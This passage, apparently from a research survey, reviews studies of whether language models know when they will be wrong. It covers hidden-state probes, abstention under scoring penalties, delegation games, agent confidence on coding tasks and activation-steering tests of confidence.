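The simplest baseline uses only the length of the question. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests with an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. A stronger baseline is a classifier that reads the whole question. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) predicted whether two models would solve mathematics problems, using test sets in which half the answers were right. Before the models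 had written anything, the probes were right 60% to 76% of the time. BERT, an older language model that saw only the text, was 2 to 7 percentage points less accurate. The models' hidden states therefore contain some signal in mathematics, even though a direction trained on trivia misses it.

Models also seem to represent how hard people find a problem. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. The probes' predictions had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with difficulty for people, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. The weaker signal still predicted the model's failures better than the students' ratings did.

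The strictest of these baselines is a probe that predicts a model's errors from another model's activations. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared such probes with probes on the model's own activations. On the full test sets, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. Both models were right or both were wrong on about 75% to 80% of questions, so a probe on the other model's activations could do well by predicting that other model's errors.

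Ashuach and colleagues then tested the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own activations now had a small advantage on factual questions, mostly 0.015 to 0.034 in AUC when the outside models included a larger one, but no advantage in mathematics. A model's activations may therefore contain some information about which facts it can recall that other models' activations lack, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem can be predicted equally well from other models' activations.

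Directions trained on trivia fail on word problems, perhaps partly because they track how familiar the people and things in a question are. When Ashuach and colleagues cut questions down to names and nouns, probes could still predict much of the models' success on factual questions, but not on GSM1K, a set of word problems similar to GSM8K. Success on trivia seems to depend largely on how familiar its subjects are, while success on word problems depends on how the problem is built.

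Comparing answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty. For Qwen3-Coder, Campos and colleagues found that a probe given only the programming problem predicted success about as well (0.891) as one also given the finished program (0.886). When they compared right and wrong programs for the same problem, the scores were 0.514 and 0.553, close to chance. Such a probe can help a developer decide which problems need checking, but is little help in choosing between attempts at one problem.

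Probes on gpt-oss-20b did better on this test, scoring 0.772 in the programming language they were trained on but 0.609 in other languages. Much of what carried over for both models was therefore information about the problem.

### One shared signal or several

Azizian and colleagues conclude that models have several separate signals of correctness. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that general and domain-specific signals can exist together, and that a probe trained on one domain may miss the general signal. Their probes detect false statements and lies rather than predict a model's mistakes, but the argument applies to both.

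In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. They scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. But a single probe trained on every kind of example did well on all of them, so poor transfer between two domains does not rule out one direction that works in both.

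A direction that works in every domain may still combine separate signals. Suppose again that activations have two numbers, and that right and wrong answers differ only in the first number for trivia and only in the second for mathematics. A probe trained on trivia uses only the first number, so it fails in mathematics. A probe that adds the two numbers works in both domains, even though they share no signal. Ying and colleagues allow for this possibility, and a result from Azizian and colleagues is consistent with it. One probe trained on all seven tasks performed about as well as the sum of seven probes trained on one task each, and only slightly worse than using a separate probe for each task.

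A better way to look for a shared signal is to test probes on a domain left out of training. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks, and the probes did poorly on this test. However, Ying and colleagues cite Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), who trained probes on more than 40 datasets and found that the probes transferred well to new tasks. Six tasks may be too few to separate a general signal from features specific to each task.

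Comparing probes' directions can also make them look more different than they are. Activations in Llama-3.3-70B have 8,192 numbers, but most of their variation in these experiments lies along fewer than 100 directions. A probe's weights elsewhere hardly affect its scores, but they do affect ordinary cosine similarity. Ying and colleagues therefore compare two probes, a and b, using the covariance Σ of the test activations:

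similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The close fit is expected, since a probe that scores examples much as the target domain's own probe does should perform about as well. But it shows that two probes can have very different weights and still read much the same information.

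The same caution applies to probes that select different neurons. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained classifiers on the same domain with different random seeds, on average only 47% of the neurons selected in either run were selected in both. Low overlap between domains is evidence of separate signals only to the extent that it falls below this figure.

The choice of layer matters too. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose each model's layer using TriviaQA. For Llama 3.3 70B this was layer 76, where the AUROC on GSM8K was 0.50. At layer 32 it was 0.63, although choosing a layer by its test-set result overstates the probe's performance. A linear probe can also miss information that a more flexible one can detect. Lugoloobi and colleagues got 0.64 from a linear probe and 0.76 from a small neural network in mathematics, with GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting.

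### Signals a model may not use

Even a reliable probe shows only that information is present in the activations. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-3B's written solutions to 100 mathematics problems and tested it on 200 new ones. The probe separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. That stated confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 when the model was right and 4.55 when it was wrong.

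Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model conceals what it knows, but their probe learned from graded solutions, and the model may be unable to use the same information when it states its confidence. The probe was also much less useful for choosing between solutions to one problem. With 12 attempts per problem, choosing the attempt the probe rated best gave 62% accuracy, while choosing the most common answer gave 75%. Much of the high AUROC may therefore reflect how hard each problem was.

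Vaddi and Vaddi used classifiers to select neurons that helped predict errors. Setting these neurons to zero in three models did not prevent errors; the error rate within the same domain changed by only 0.2 percentage points.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that some of their models occasionally answered "I don't know" without being told that they could, mostly on questions with very low scores. This is consistent with the models using the signal to decide whether to answer. However, the researchers counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they trained the direction, so the low scores may partly result from that labelling. To find out whether a model acts on such a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's decisions change too.

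## Choosing whether to act when mistakes are costly

A model that uses its confidence to decide whether to answer should decline more questions as the penalty for mistakes rises. Wang and colleagues found that models almost never abstained, which suggests that models do not use the information they have about their own abilities. Barkan and colleagues found that models made consistent but overconfident choices, which suggests that models have too little of this information. The two explanations are compatible. Other experiments suggest that models can act on their confidence in a simple choice but hardly adjust to the size of the stakes, and that the wording of the offer to abstain matters more than the penalty.

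### Penalties of up to 100

Wang and colleagues built RiskEval, a test in which the prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer and lets the model reply "ABSTAIN" for zero points. Ten models answered questions from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K. Their stated confidence stayed flat as the penalty rose, as it should, because a penalty does not change the chance that an answer is right. But they should have abstained more often, and their decisions hardly changed.

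The main measure, policy consistency, is the share of questions on which a model's decision matches what its stated confidence justifies. A second measure, normalised regret, is 0 when the decision matches and otherwise equals the distance between the stated confidence and the threshold. The table gives averages for seven of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 and above.

| Model | Stated confidence | Policy consistency | Normalised regret |
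|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-Next (thinking) | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-nano are similarly consistent, but GPT-5-nano's decisions are much harder to defend. The confidence threshold for answering is 0.91 at a penalty of 10 and 0.99 at a penalty of 100. GPT-4.1-mini answers when its stated confidence is slightly below the threshold, while GPT-5-nano answers when its stated confidence is about 0.5. A small error in reported confidence could explain GPT-4.1-mini's inconsistency, but not GPT-5-nano's.

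Policy consistency also rewards overconfidence, since a model that answers everything with 100% confidence gets perfect consistency. On GSM8K with high penalties, Llama 4 Maverick had an average confidence of 0.999 and a consistency of 0.994. GPT-5-nano's consistency was only 0.02, because it kept answering even though its average stated confidence was only 0.81. Yet it got more than 90% of the questions right and earned a small positive score, so its decisions were better than its stated confidence implied.

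On Humanity's Last Exam, all ten models scored well below zero when the penalty for wrong answers was high, though they could have scored zero by never answering. An external rule that applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence would have avoided much of this loss. In a second version of the prompt, the researchers told models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, and to abstain if it was too low, but abstention and consistency barely changed.

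Wang and colleagues see this as evidence of a deep tendency to answer. But both versions of the prompt also described the model as an expert test-taker and included the instruction "Provide your best answer", which discourages abstention. If training has taught models to guess on tests, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues, the prompt may have strengthened the habit it was meant to overcome.

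### Nine coding contracts

Barkan and colleagues have the model act as a contractor that receives nine offers in a row, each to write Python code for a gain or loss of $1. The model estimates its chance of success and accepts or declines in the same line. If it accepts, it writes the code and learns the result. Earlier offers, decisions and results stay in the conversation, so the model can learn from them.

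The researchers took 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. For two newer models, they replaced tasks that did not fit this pattern. Each of the nine offers could be solvable or unsolvable, and they ran every model through all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences. Half of all offers were solvable, so accepting or declining every offer would earn nothing on average, while perfect choices would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

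This selection left out every task that some models could solve and others could not, so a model could do well with only a general sense of which tasks are hard.

By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had learned to accept about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed. GPT-4.5 and the Claude Sonnet models improved most, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models remained overconfident, putting their average chance of success above 50% even after a series of offers in which half the tasks were too hard for them.

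Profits rose mainly because the models accepted fewer contracts. Since half the offers are solvable, the average profit is

profit per offer = ½ × (share of solvable offers accepted − share of unsolvable offers accepted)

A model that accepts every offer earns nothing, however well its confidence ranks the tasks. Suppose a model's confidence has an AUROC of 0.76. With a low cut-off, it might accept 98% of solvable offers and 84% of unsolvable ones, and earn 7 cents per offer. Raising the cut-off without changing the ranking might lower those rates to 69% and 31%, and increase earnings to 19 cents per offer. In the experiment, AUROC improved only slightly for most models, so they had mainly become more selective and were not much better at telling which tasks they could do.

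### What counts as rational

To test whether these decisions were rational, the researchers grouped them by the model's running profit, w. For each group, they found the confidence cut-off that best separated accepted offers from declined ones. Nearly all decisions fell on the expected side of it.

They then worked out how much each model would have to value different amounts of money for its cut-offs to make sense. If a model is indifferent at a cut-off of p, the value u it places on each total must satisfy

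p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Suppose the cut-off is 0.7 when the model has earned nothing. Setting u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1 gives u(−1) = −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3, so losing a dollar matters about 2.3 times as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense. A risk-neutral model would have a cut-off of 0.5.

The researchers also checked that each model valued more money above less, as a rational agent should. This adds little, because the equation can be rearranged as

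u(w + 1) − u(w) = ((1 − p) / p) × (u(w) − u(w − 1))

Each extra dollar then has a positive value for any cut-off between 0 and 1, so almost any set of cut-offs would pass. The evidence for rationality comes from the first check, which shows that models accepted work when their stated confidence was high enough and declined it otherwise, but not that their cut-offs were sensible. If a model accepted an even bet only when its chance of winning was at least 70%, this would count as risk aversion in the analysis, though it could equally be a mistake.

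### Why the two results differ

Every contract had a possible gain of $1 and a possible loss of $1, so a model that used the same cut-off whatever the stakes would still look rational. This flaw would show up in RiskEval, where the correct threshold rises from 0.09 at the lowest penalty to 0.99 at the highest. The contract results do not show that models can adjust to costly mistakes, so they do not contradict Wang and colleagues.

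A fixed cut-off cannot fully explain the results, however, because models in the contract game behaved as if they disliked losses, and with the same attitude they would have abstained often in RiskEval. The two studies used mostly different models and had them make decisions in different ways. In the contract game, a model estimated its chances and chose whether to take the work before writing any code, and its instructions were to decline work it was not confident about. In RiskEval, a model had to answer, rate its confidence and consider abstaining in one reply.

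An earlier experiment suggests that combining these steps matters. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, tested six models from 2024 on multiple-choice questions under different scoring rules. Under one rule, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never improve the score. The models still refused only 6% to 42% of the GPQA questions. Moderate overconfidence doesn't explain this, since any doubt at all is a reason to refuse.

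The researchers then offered the same payoffs as a gamble with no question to answer. The models refused the gamble 93% to 99% of the time. They could evidently weigh gains against losses, but often failed to do so while answering a question.

Splitting the work into separate calls helped. The model first answered, then estimated its confidence, and then decided whether to submit the answer. On GPQA, with one point for a right answer and a penalty of eight for a wrong one, this raised the average score from −3.47 to −1.31. Asking for the same three steps in a single reply gave −3.43. The split version still did worse than refusing every question, which would have scored zero. It also slightly lowered scores when the penalty was small, because the models refused questions they should have tried.

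### The offer to abstain matters more than the stakes

RiskEval's low abstention may also depend on how its prompt presented the option to abstain. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models received 500 factual questions under a rule that gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. Under this rule, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above t. Setting t to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 gives the same thresholds as penalties of 1, 3 and 9 in the earlier scheme.

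In one version of the prompt, Moon added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table gives average abstention.

| Prompt | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a huge effect on abstention, while raising the threshold had almost none. With the extra line, Microsoft's Phi-4, one of the larger models in a further test, abstained on 38% of questions at the lowest threshold and 41% at the highest, so the limited room for abstention to rise above 93% does not explain why the threshold had so little effect.

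Without the line, the small models abstained slightly less at stricter thresholds. When tested at five thresholds, a model declined an average of 13.5% of questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one, which no fixed estimate of its chances of being correct could justify.

A different offer to abstain might therefore have produced much more abstention in RiskEval, but that alone would not have shown that the models were taking the penalty into account.

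Moon also removed the need for self-knowledge by telling each model the probability that its answer was right and asking whether to give the answer or abstain. On a measure where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the small models averaged 0.04. They averaged 0.18 when the prompt presented only the abstract choice, without a question. This gap is in the same direction as the one between exam questions and simple gambles. Some models seemed to mix the stated probability with their own view of the answer, so the test does not fully isolate their use of the threshold.

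Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on this measure. They could apply a rule to a given probability, but with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold increased their abstention on their own answers by only about 3 percentage points.

Training did not reliably fix this. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain correctly at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at other thresholds. The model answered 17% of questions at 0.3 but 31% at 0.5, although it should answer fewer as the threshold rises. At 0.75 it answered only 1%, but adding a request for a short reply raised this to more than 90%. A later version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same request made it answer most of the questions it had previously declined.

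The evidence from larger models is more encouraging, though limited. In a case study Moon describes, four frontier models abstained more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored below a model that always abstained.

### More accurate models can make costlier decisions

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Half of its 15,000 questions have an answer. The other half lack necessary information or contain a false premise, so the model should refuse them or ask for clarification.

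Each question has its own cost for a mistake, L. To set it, the researchers had language models compare four questions at a time and pick those where failure would have the most and least serious consequences. A right answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs L, and refusing an answerable question costs 2, because the user must then look for help elsewhere. For an answerable question, the model should answer if

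c ≥ (L − 2) / (L + 1)

If a mistake carries a penalty of 8, the threshold is 0.67. It would be 0.89 if refusing had no penalty. The final score runs from 0 for the worst possible decisions to 1 for the best.

| Model | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 0.779 |
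| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered many more questions correctly than GPT-5, but its score was slightly lower because it also answered more questions that it should have refused. Turning on reasoning had a similar effect in four models. It raised accuracy on answerable questions by 7 to 18 percentage points but lowered correct refusals by 9 to 24 points. Overall scores changed by between −0.06 and +0.03.

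These scores combine two skills, because refusing a question with a false premise requires a model to notice a flaw in the question rather than doubt its own knowledge. The benchmark shows that greater accuracy need not lead to better decisions. However, the stakes vary only between questions, so it cannot show whether a model would become more careful if the same mistake had worse consequences.

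### Handing questions to a teammate

Abstaining usually earns a fixed amount. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) introduces the Delegate Game, in which the value of handing over a question depends on who receives it. The model first sees how a teammate performed on similar questions. Then, without stating its confidence, it answers each new question or delegates it, aiming to maximise the pair's total number of correct answers.

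The model should answer when it is more likely than its teammate to be right. A better teammate therefore raises the threshold for answering, much as a larger penalty does in RiskEval. Nearly all the models delegated more to better teammates, whereas most models facing larger penalties did not adjust in the right direction. The difference is perhaps because the models could see the teammate's record. But some hardly delegated even when the teammate had got everything right, and OpenAI's models almost always leaned towards answering.

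Ackerman measured how strongly models' decisions to keep a question correlated with having answered it correctly in an earlier test, after controlling for visible clues such as topic and length. The correlation never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. It reached nearly 0.5 in a more sensitive analysis that used the probabilities some models had assigned to the answer options. The models seem to have made weak use of some internal sign of confidence.

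The models also relied on misleading clues. Several were more likely to delegate questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at those. Nearly 30% of the visible features that predicted delegation were associated with questions the models were more likely to get right.

If a model is right on 50% of questions and its teammate on 60%, and the model knows exactly which questions it would miss, it can delegate those and answer the rest itself. Together they would get 50% + 0.6 × 50% = 80% right, well above the 60% the teammate would get alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its teammate together scored higher than the better of the two alone on any set of questions, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on the factual questions of SimpleQA.

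An earlier report on the game, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, used a lower standard, comparing each model's accuracy in the game with its own accuracy on the full set of questions. Eight of 11 models improved on GPQA, but only two improved on SimpleQA. Several more improved on SimpleQA when its questions were made multiple choice, so the answer format again affected how well models used their knowledge.

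In Ackerman's second game, a model sees a question it has answered before and is told that its answer was wrong, but is not shown that answer. To avoid repeating it, the model has to predict what it would say. Ackerman compared this with a neutral version in which the earlier answer had gone missing. After allowing for how often models changed their answers in the neutral version, even the best models changed them only about half as often as they should have. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the only models whose results on both sets of questions could not be explained by a simpler strategy, such as picking at random. They did not lead in the Delegate Game, so predicting an answer and judging whether it is right may be separate skills.

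### Confidence during long tasks

On a long task, an agent can reconsider at every step whether to continue, stop or ask for help. Barkan and colleagues tested whether models get better at predicting their own success as they work. Ten models attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

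All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early and then fell below its starting level. They quickly became confident about tasks they went on to solve, but slowly became confident about tasks they went on to fail too. Confidence after submission distinguished success from failure significantly better than confidence at the first step for only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI. Reasoning models did no better than the rest.

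In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a second copy of each model judge the work on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The judge could read the files but could not run code or tests. The table gives the average predicted chance of success at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
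| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After reading the finished code | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After looking for bugs in the finished code | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Gemini's judge predicted a 77% success rate for finished work that succeeded 22% of the time. Agents that can run tests may do better, but a developer who relied on one of these judges to approve code by reading it would accept many failures.

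Confidence fell during the work, whereas it rose for the Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment. The studies used different tasks and models. One had the working model act as judge, while the other used a second copy, which was also told to look for signs of confusion. Claude Opus 4.5 had too little confidence three-quarters of the way through the work but far too much once it saw the finished code, so the estimates depended heavily on what the judge saw and how the researchers asked.

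The falling confidence was little help in deciding when to stop. At the three-quarter point, AUROC was 0.53 for GPT-5.2 Codex and 0.52 for Claude Opus 4.5, barely above chance. A rule that stopped work when either model's confidence was low would have ended successful and failing attempts at almost the same rate. Gemini 3 Pro did better, at 0.64, but was still far too confident.

Asking the judge to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for working and broken code, so a simple correction to its ordinary estimates would have calibrated them even better. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 lowered theirs more for broken code, which suggests they found real problems, though 100 tasks were too few to rule out chance.

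## Whether internal confidence causes a model to answer or abstain

In the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, models' decisions followed their stated confidence, but something else, such as how familiar a task looks, could have influenced both. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested for a causal effect by changing a model's activations and counting how often it then abstained. They conclude that models use confidence to control whether they answer. Their experiments show that an internal signal resembling confidence affects abstention, but this signal is only loosely related to whether the model's answer is correct.

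### Confidence without an option to abstain

The researchers gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. Another model had written the wrong options, and some were easy to rule out. For example, one option for a question about who won an engineering award was "Golden Gate". The researchers asked for a single digit as the answer, so the models could not write out their reasoning.

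In the first phase, the models had to pick one of the four options, and the researchers measured confidence in two ways. The first was the probability a model assigned to the digit it chose. The raw probabilities were too high, so the researchers divided the scores used to compute them by a constant, chosen to give good calibration on 1,000 other questions. For the second, verbal confidence, they showed the model its answer and asked it to pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

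The researchers were right to measure confidence before mentioning abstention, because the option to abstain takes some probability away from the four answers. Confidence measured with that option present would already reflect the decision it is meant to explain.

### Free abstention

In the second phase, the same questions had a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry, although every question had a correct answer.

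Confidence from the first phase predicted which questions a model would decline in the second. For GPT-4o, an increase of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily the researchers could find relevant text on Wikipedia. But confidence alone left much unexplained, scoring 0.11 on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing from the overall abstention rate and 1 means perfect prediction.

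The table shows how much the models gained by abstaining. AUROC is for the probability-based measure of confidence on the same 1,000 questions.

| Model | Accuracy when it had to answer | Abstention | Accuracy on the rest | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 0.75 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 0.63 |

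The accuracies for Qwen and Gemma on the remaining questions are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers. The paper's text gives slightly higher figures, 73.1% for Qwen and 60.5% for Gemma. The main text also reports an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o, but that comes from the questions used for calibration.

GPT-4o clearly made poor use of the information in its own probabilities when choosing which questions to decline. It declined more than half of them, yet its accuracy on the rest rose by only 5.4 percentage points. If it had answered the same number of questions but chosen those where its confidence was highest, its accuracy would have been roughly 82% with an AUROC of 0.75, or about 94% with an AUROC of 0.90. These estimates assume that confidence is normally distributed with equal variance for right and wrong answers. Part of the shortfall may come from changes in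 GPT-4o's preferred answer, since its original choice remained the strongest of the four on only 82% of questions.

Whether this abstention was worthwhile depends on the penalty for a mistake, L. GPT-4o answered 30.0% of questions correctly and 13.4% incorrectly when it could abstain, so its average scores were

with abstention: 0.300 − 0.134L

without abstention: 0.637 − 0.363L

GPT-4o's choices about when to abstain beat both answering every question and declining every question only within a narrow range, when the penalty for a mistake was between about 1.5 and 2.2 times the reward for a right answer. Below that range, it would have done better to answer every question, and above it, to decline every question.

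One reason may be that the models also relied on a worse signal, their verbal confidence. It barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.53 to 0.60), but it helped predict abstention in all four models even after the researchers accounted for the probability-based measure. The two measures correlated at only 0.32 to 0.43. In Gemma, activations from just before the answer predicted abstention even after the researchers accounted for both measures (AUROC 0.77). The researchers could not identify what extra information these activations carried. A probe trained to predict correctness added nothing to the prediction of abstention (AUROC 0.51).

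### Steering the activations

The third phase used steering to test whether internal confidence causes Gemma 3 27B to answer or abstain. Steering means adding a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to a model's activations while it processes a prompt. If the vector represents confidence, adding it should make the model abstain less, and subtracting it should make it abstain more.

To build the vector, the researchers used questions from the second phase that Gemma had answered correctly. They scored each by its margin, the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. They then chose 25 questions with high margins and 25 with low ones, and subtracted the average activations:

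v = μ(high margin) − μ(low margin)

They scaled v to 3% of the typical size of a layer's activations, multiplied it by values between −2 and 2, and added it to one layer at a time. The table gives averages over layers 30 to 40 for 500 questions not used to build v.

| Steering | Abstention | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% |
| None | 28.2% | not given |
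| Strongest towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% |

The swing of 59.5 percentage points shows that the vector has a large causal effect on abstention, but the abstentions it caused were only weakly related to whether Gemma would have answered correctly. The accuracy figures imply that Gemma was right on about 51% of the additional questions it answered when steered towards high confidence, compared with 59% of those it answered even when steered towards low confidence.

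It is also unclear whether the vector represents confidence in an answer. The best answer had a higher probability on high-margin questions than on low-margin ones (0.64 against 0.29), and abstention had a lower one (0.12 against 0.27). The vector could therefore contain a direct preference for or against the abstention option.

### What mediation analysis adds

The researchers next used mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a cause among the intermediate quantities it might act through. If steering changes one of these quantities by a, and each one-unit increase in that quantity changes the outcome by b, the effect through that quantity is a × b.

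The researchers considered two steps. In the first, which they call confidence redistribution, probability shifts from abstention to the answers. In the second, the policy changes, so the model abstains more or less often at the same level of confidence. They measured the outcome as the log-odds of abstaining, where 0 means a 50% chance.

| Path from steering to abstention | Effect per unit of steering | Relative to the total effect |
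|---|---|---|
| Confidence redistribution | −0.55 | 67% |
| Change of policy | −0.22 | 26% |
| Neither | −0.32 | 39% |
| Total effect | −0.82 | 100% |

The parts add up to more than the total because effects on log-odds do not add exactly, so the 67% figure is only a rough guide. Confidence redistribution makes up about half of the three parts combined.

The first step has a more basic problem. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the fifth option was more probable than the best answer. Any vector that changed whether it abstained had to change the gap between these two probabilities, whatever the vector represented. A vector that only made the digit 5 more probable would therefore also appear to work through confidence. The analysis describes how steering changed the choice, but it is weak evidence that a judgement about correctness caused the change.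 Building the vector from activations recorded before the model was told it could abstain would give stronger evidence.

### Instructed thresholds

In the fourth phase, the researchers instructed the models to silently estimate their chance of being right and to answer only if it was above a threshold. Otherwise, the models were to choose the fifth option, which now meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. The threshold ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

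All four models abstained more as the threshold rose. For GPT-4o, the threshold and its confidence from the first phase had similar effects. To describe the decisions, Kumaran and colleagues estimated the threshold at which a model would abstain half the time:

halfway threshold = scale × confidence + shift

A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a scale of 1 and a shift of 0. If it were 80% confident, it would answer whenever the threshold was below 80%.

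| Model | Scale | Shift | Halfway threshold at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46% |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 54% |

The last column leaves out the effect of difficulty, so it describes only the hardest questions, on which DeepSeek looks almost ideal. On questions of average difficulty, the published coefficients give halfway thresholds of about 96% for DeepSeek, 70% for Qwen and 62% for Gemma. DeepSeek therefore answered these questions too readily, while the other models were too cautious at this level of confidence.

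GPT-4o's caution is easiest to see at low thresholds. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model should never abstain when the threshold is 10%, but Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at that threshold. Each ten-point increase in the threshold raised the accuracy of the answers it gave by only about one percentage point.

The choice of models and prompts limits how far these results apply. The researchers excluded Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. Most of the models Wang and colleagues tested also rarely abstained, and this study provides little evidence about such models. The original threshold prompt also failed with Gemma, which abstained on less than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma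 abstain on every question at the 100% threshold. This shows that Gemma can follow a threshold with some wording, but not that it usually would.

All the questions were factual and multiple choice, and the models are now old. Models that reason before answering may form and use confidence differently.

### Confidence as commitment

Verbal confidence predicted whether models abstained, though it predicted correctness poorly. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this in eight models, four of which reasoned before answering. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence without being told that it could later abstain. It then received its answer again and chose either to commit to it, by showing it to a fictitious user, or to say "I don't know".

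The main measure compares how well confidence predicts the two outcomes:

gap = AUROC for the decision to abstain − AUROC for correctness

The gap for stated confidence averaged 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format. It was positive in 15 of 16 tests of reasoning models. For probabilities taken from the models' output, the gap averaged close to zero.

A positive gap can arise even when stated confidence is only an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model abstains whenever its stated confidence is below 70%. Its confidence then predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, even if it predicts correctness only roughly, with an AUROC of 0.65. The gap of 0.35 would show only that the model acts on its estimate.

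Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the output probabilities could account for. In the models that did not reason first, what remained still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a rough estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and predict neither. However, a model that acts on a rough estimate also acts on the errors in it, and those errors would predict abstention without predicting correctness, as Kumaran found. In several tests, a higher remainder went with slightly lower accuracy, which neither explanation predicts.

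The evidence therefore does not settle whether stated confidence partly reflects a separate readiness to commit to an answer, or is just a poor estimate of correctness that the model still acts on. In both cases, a user who sees "90% confident" learns more about whether the model will stand by its answer than about whether the answer is right.

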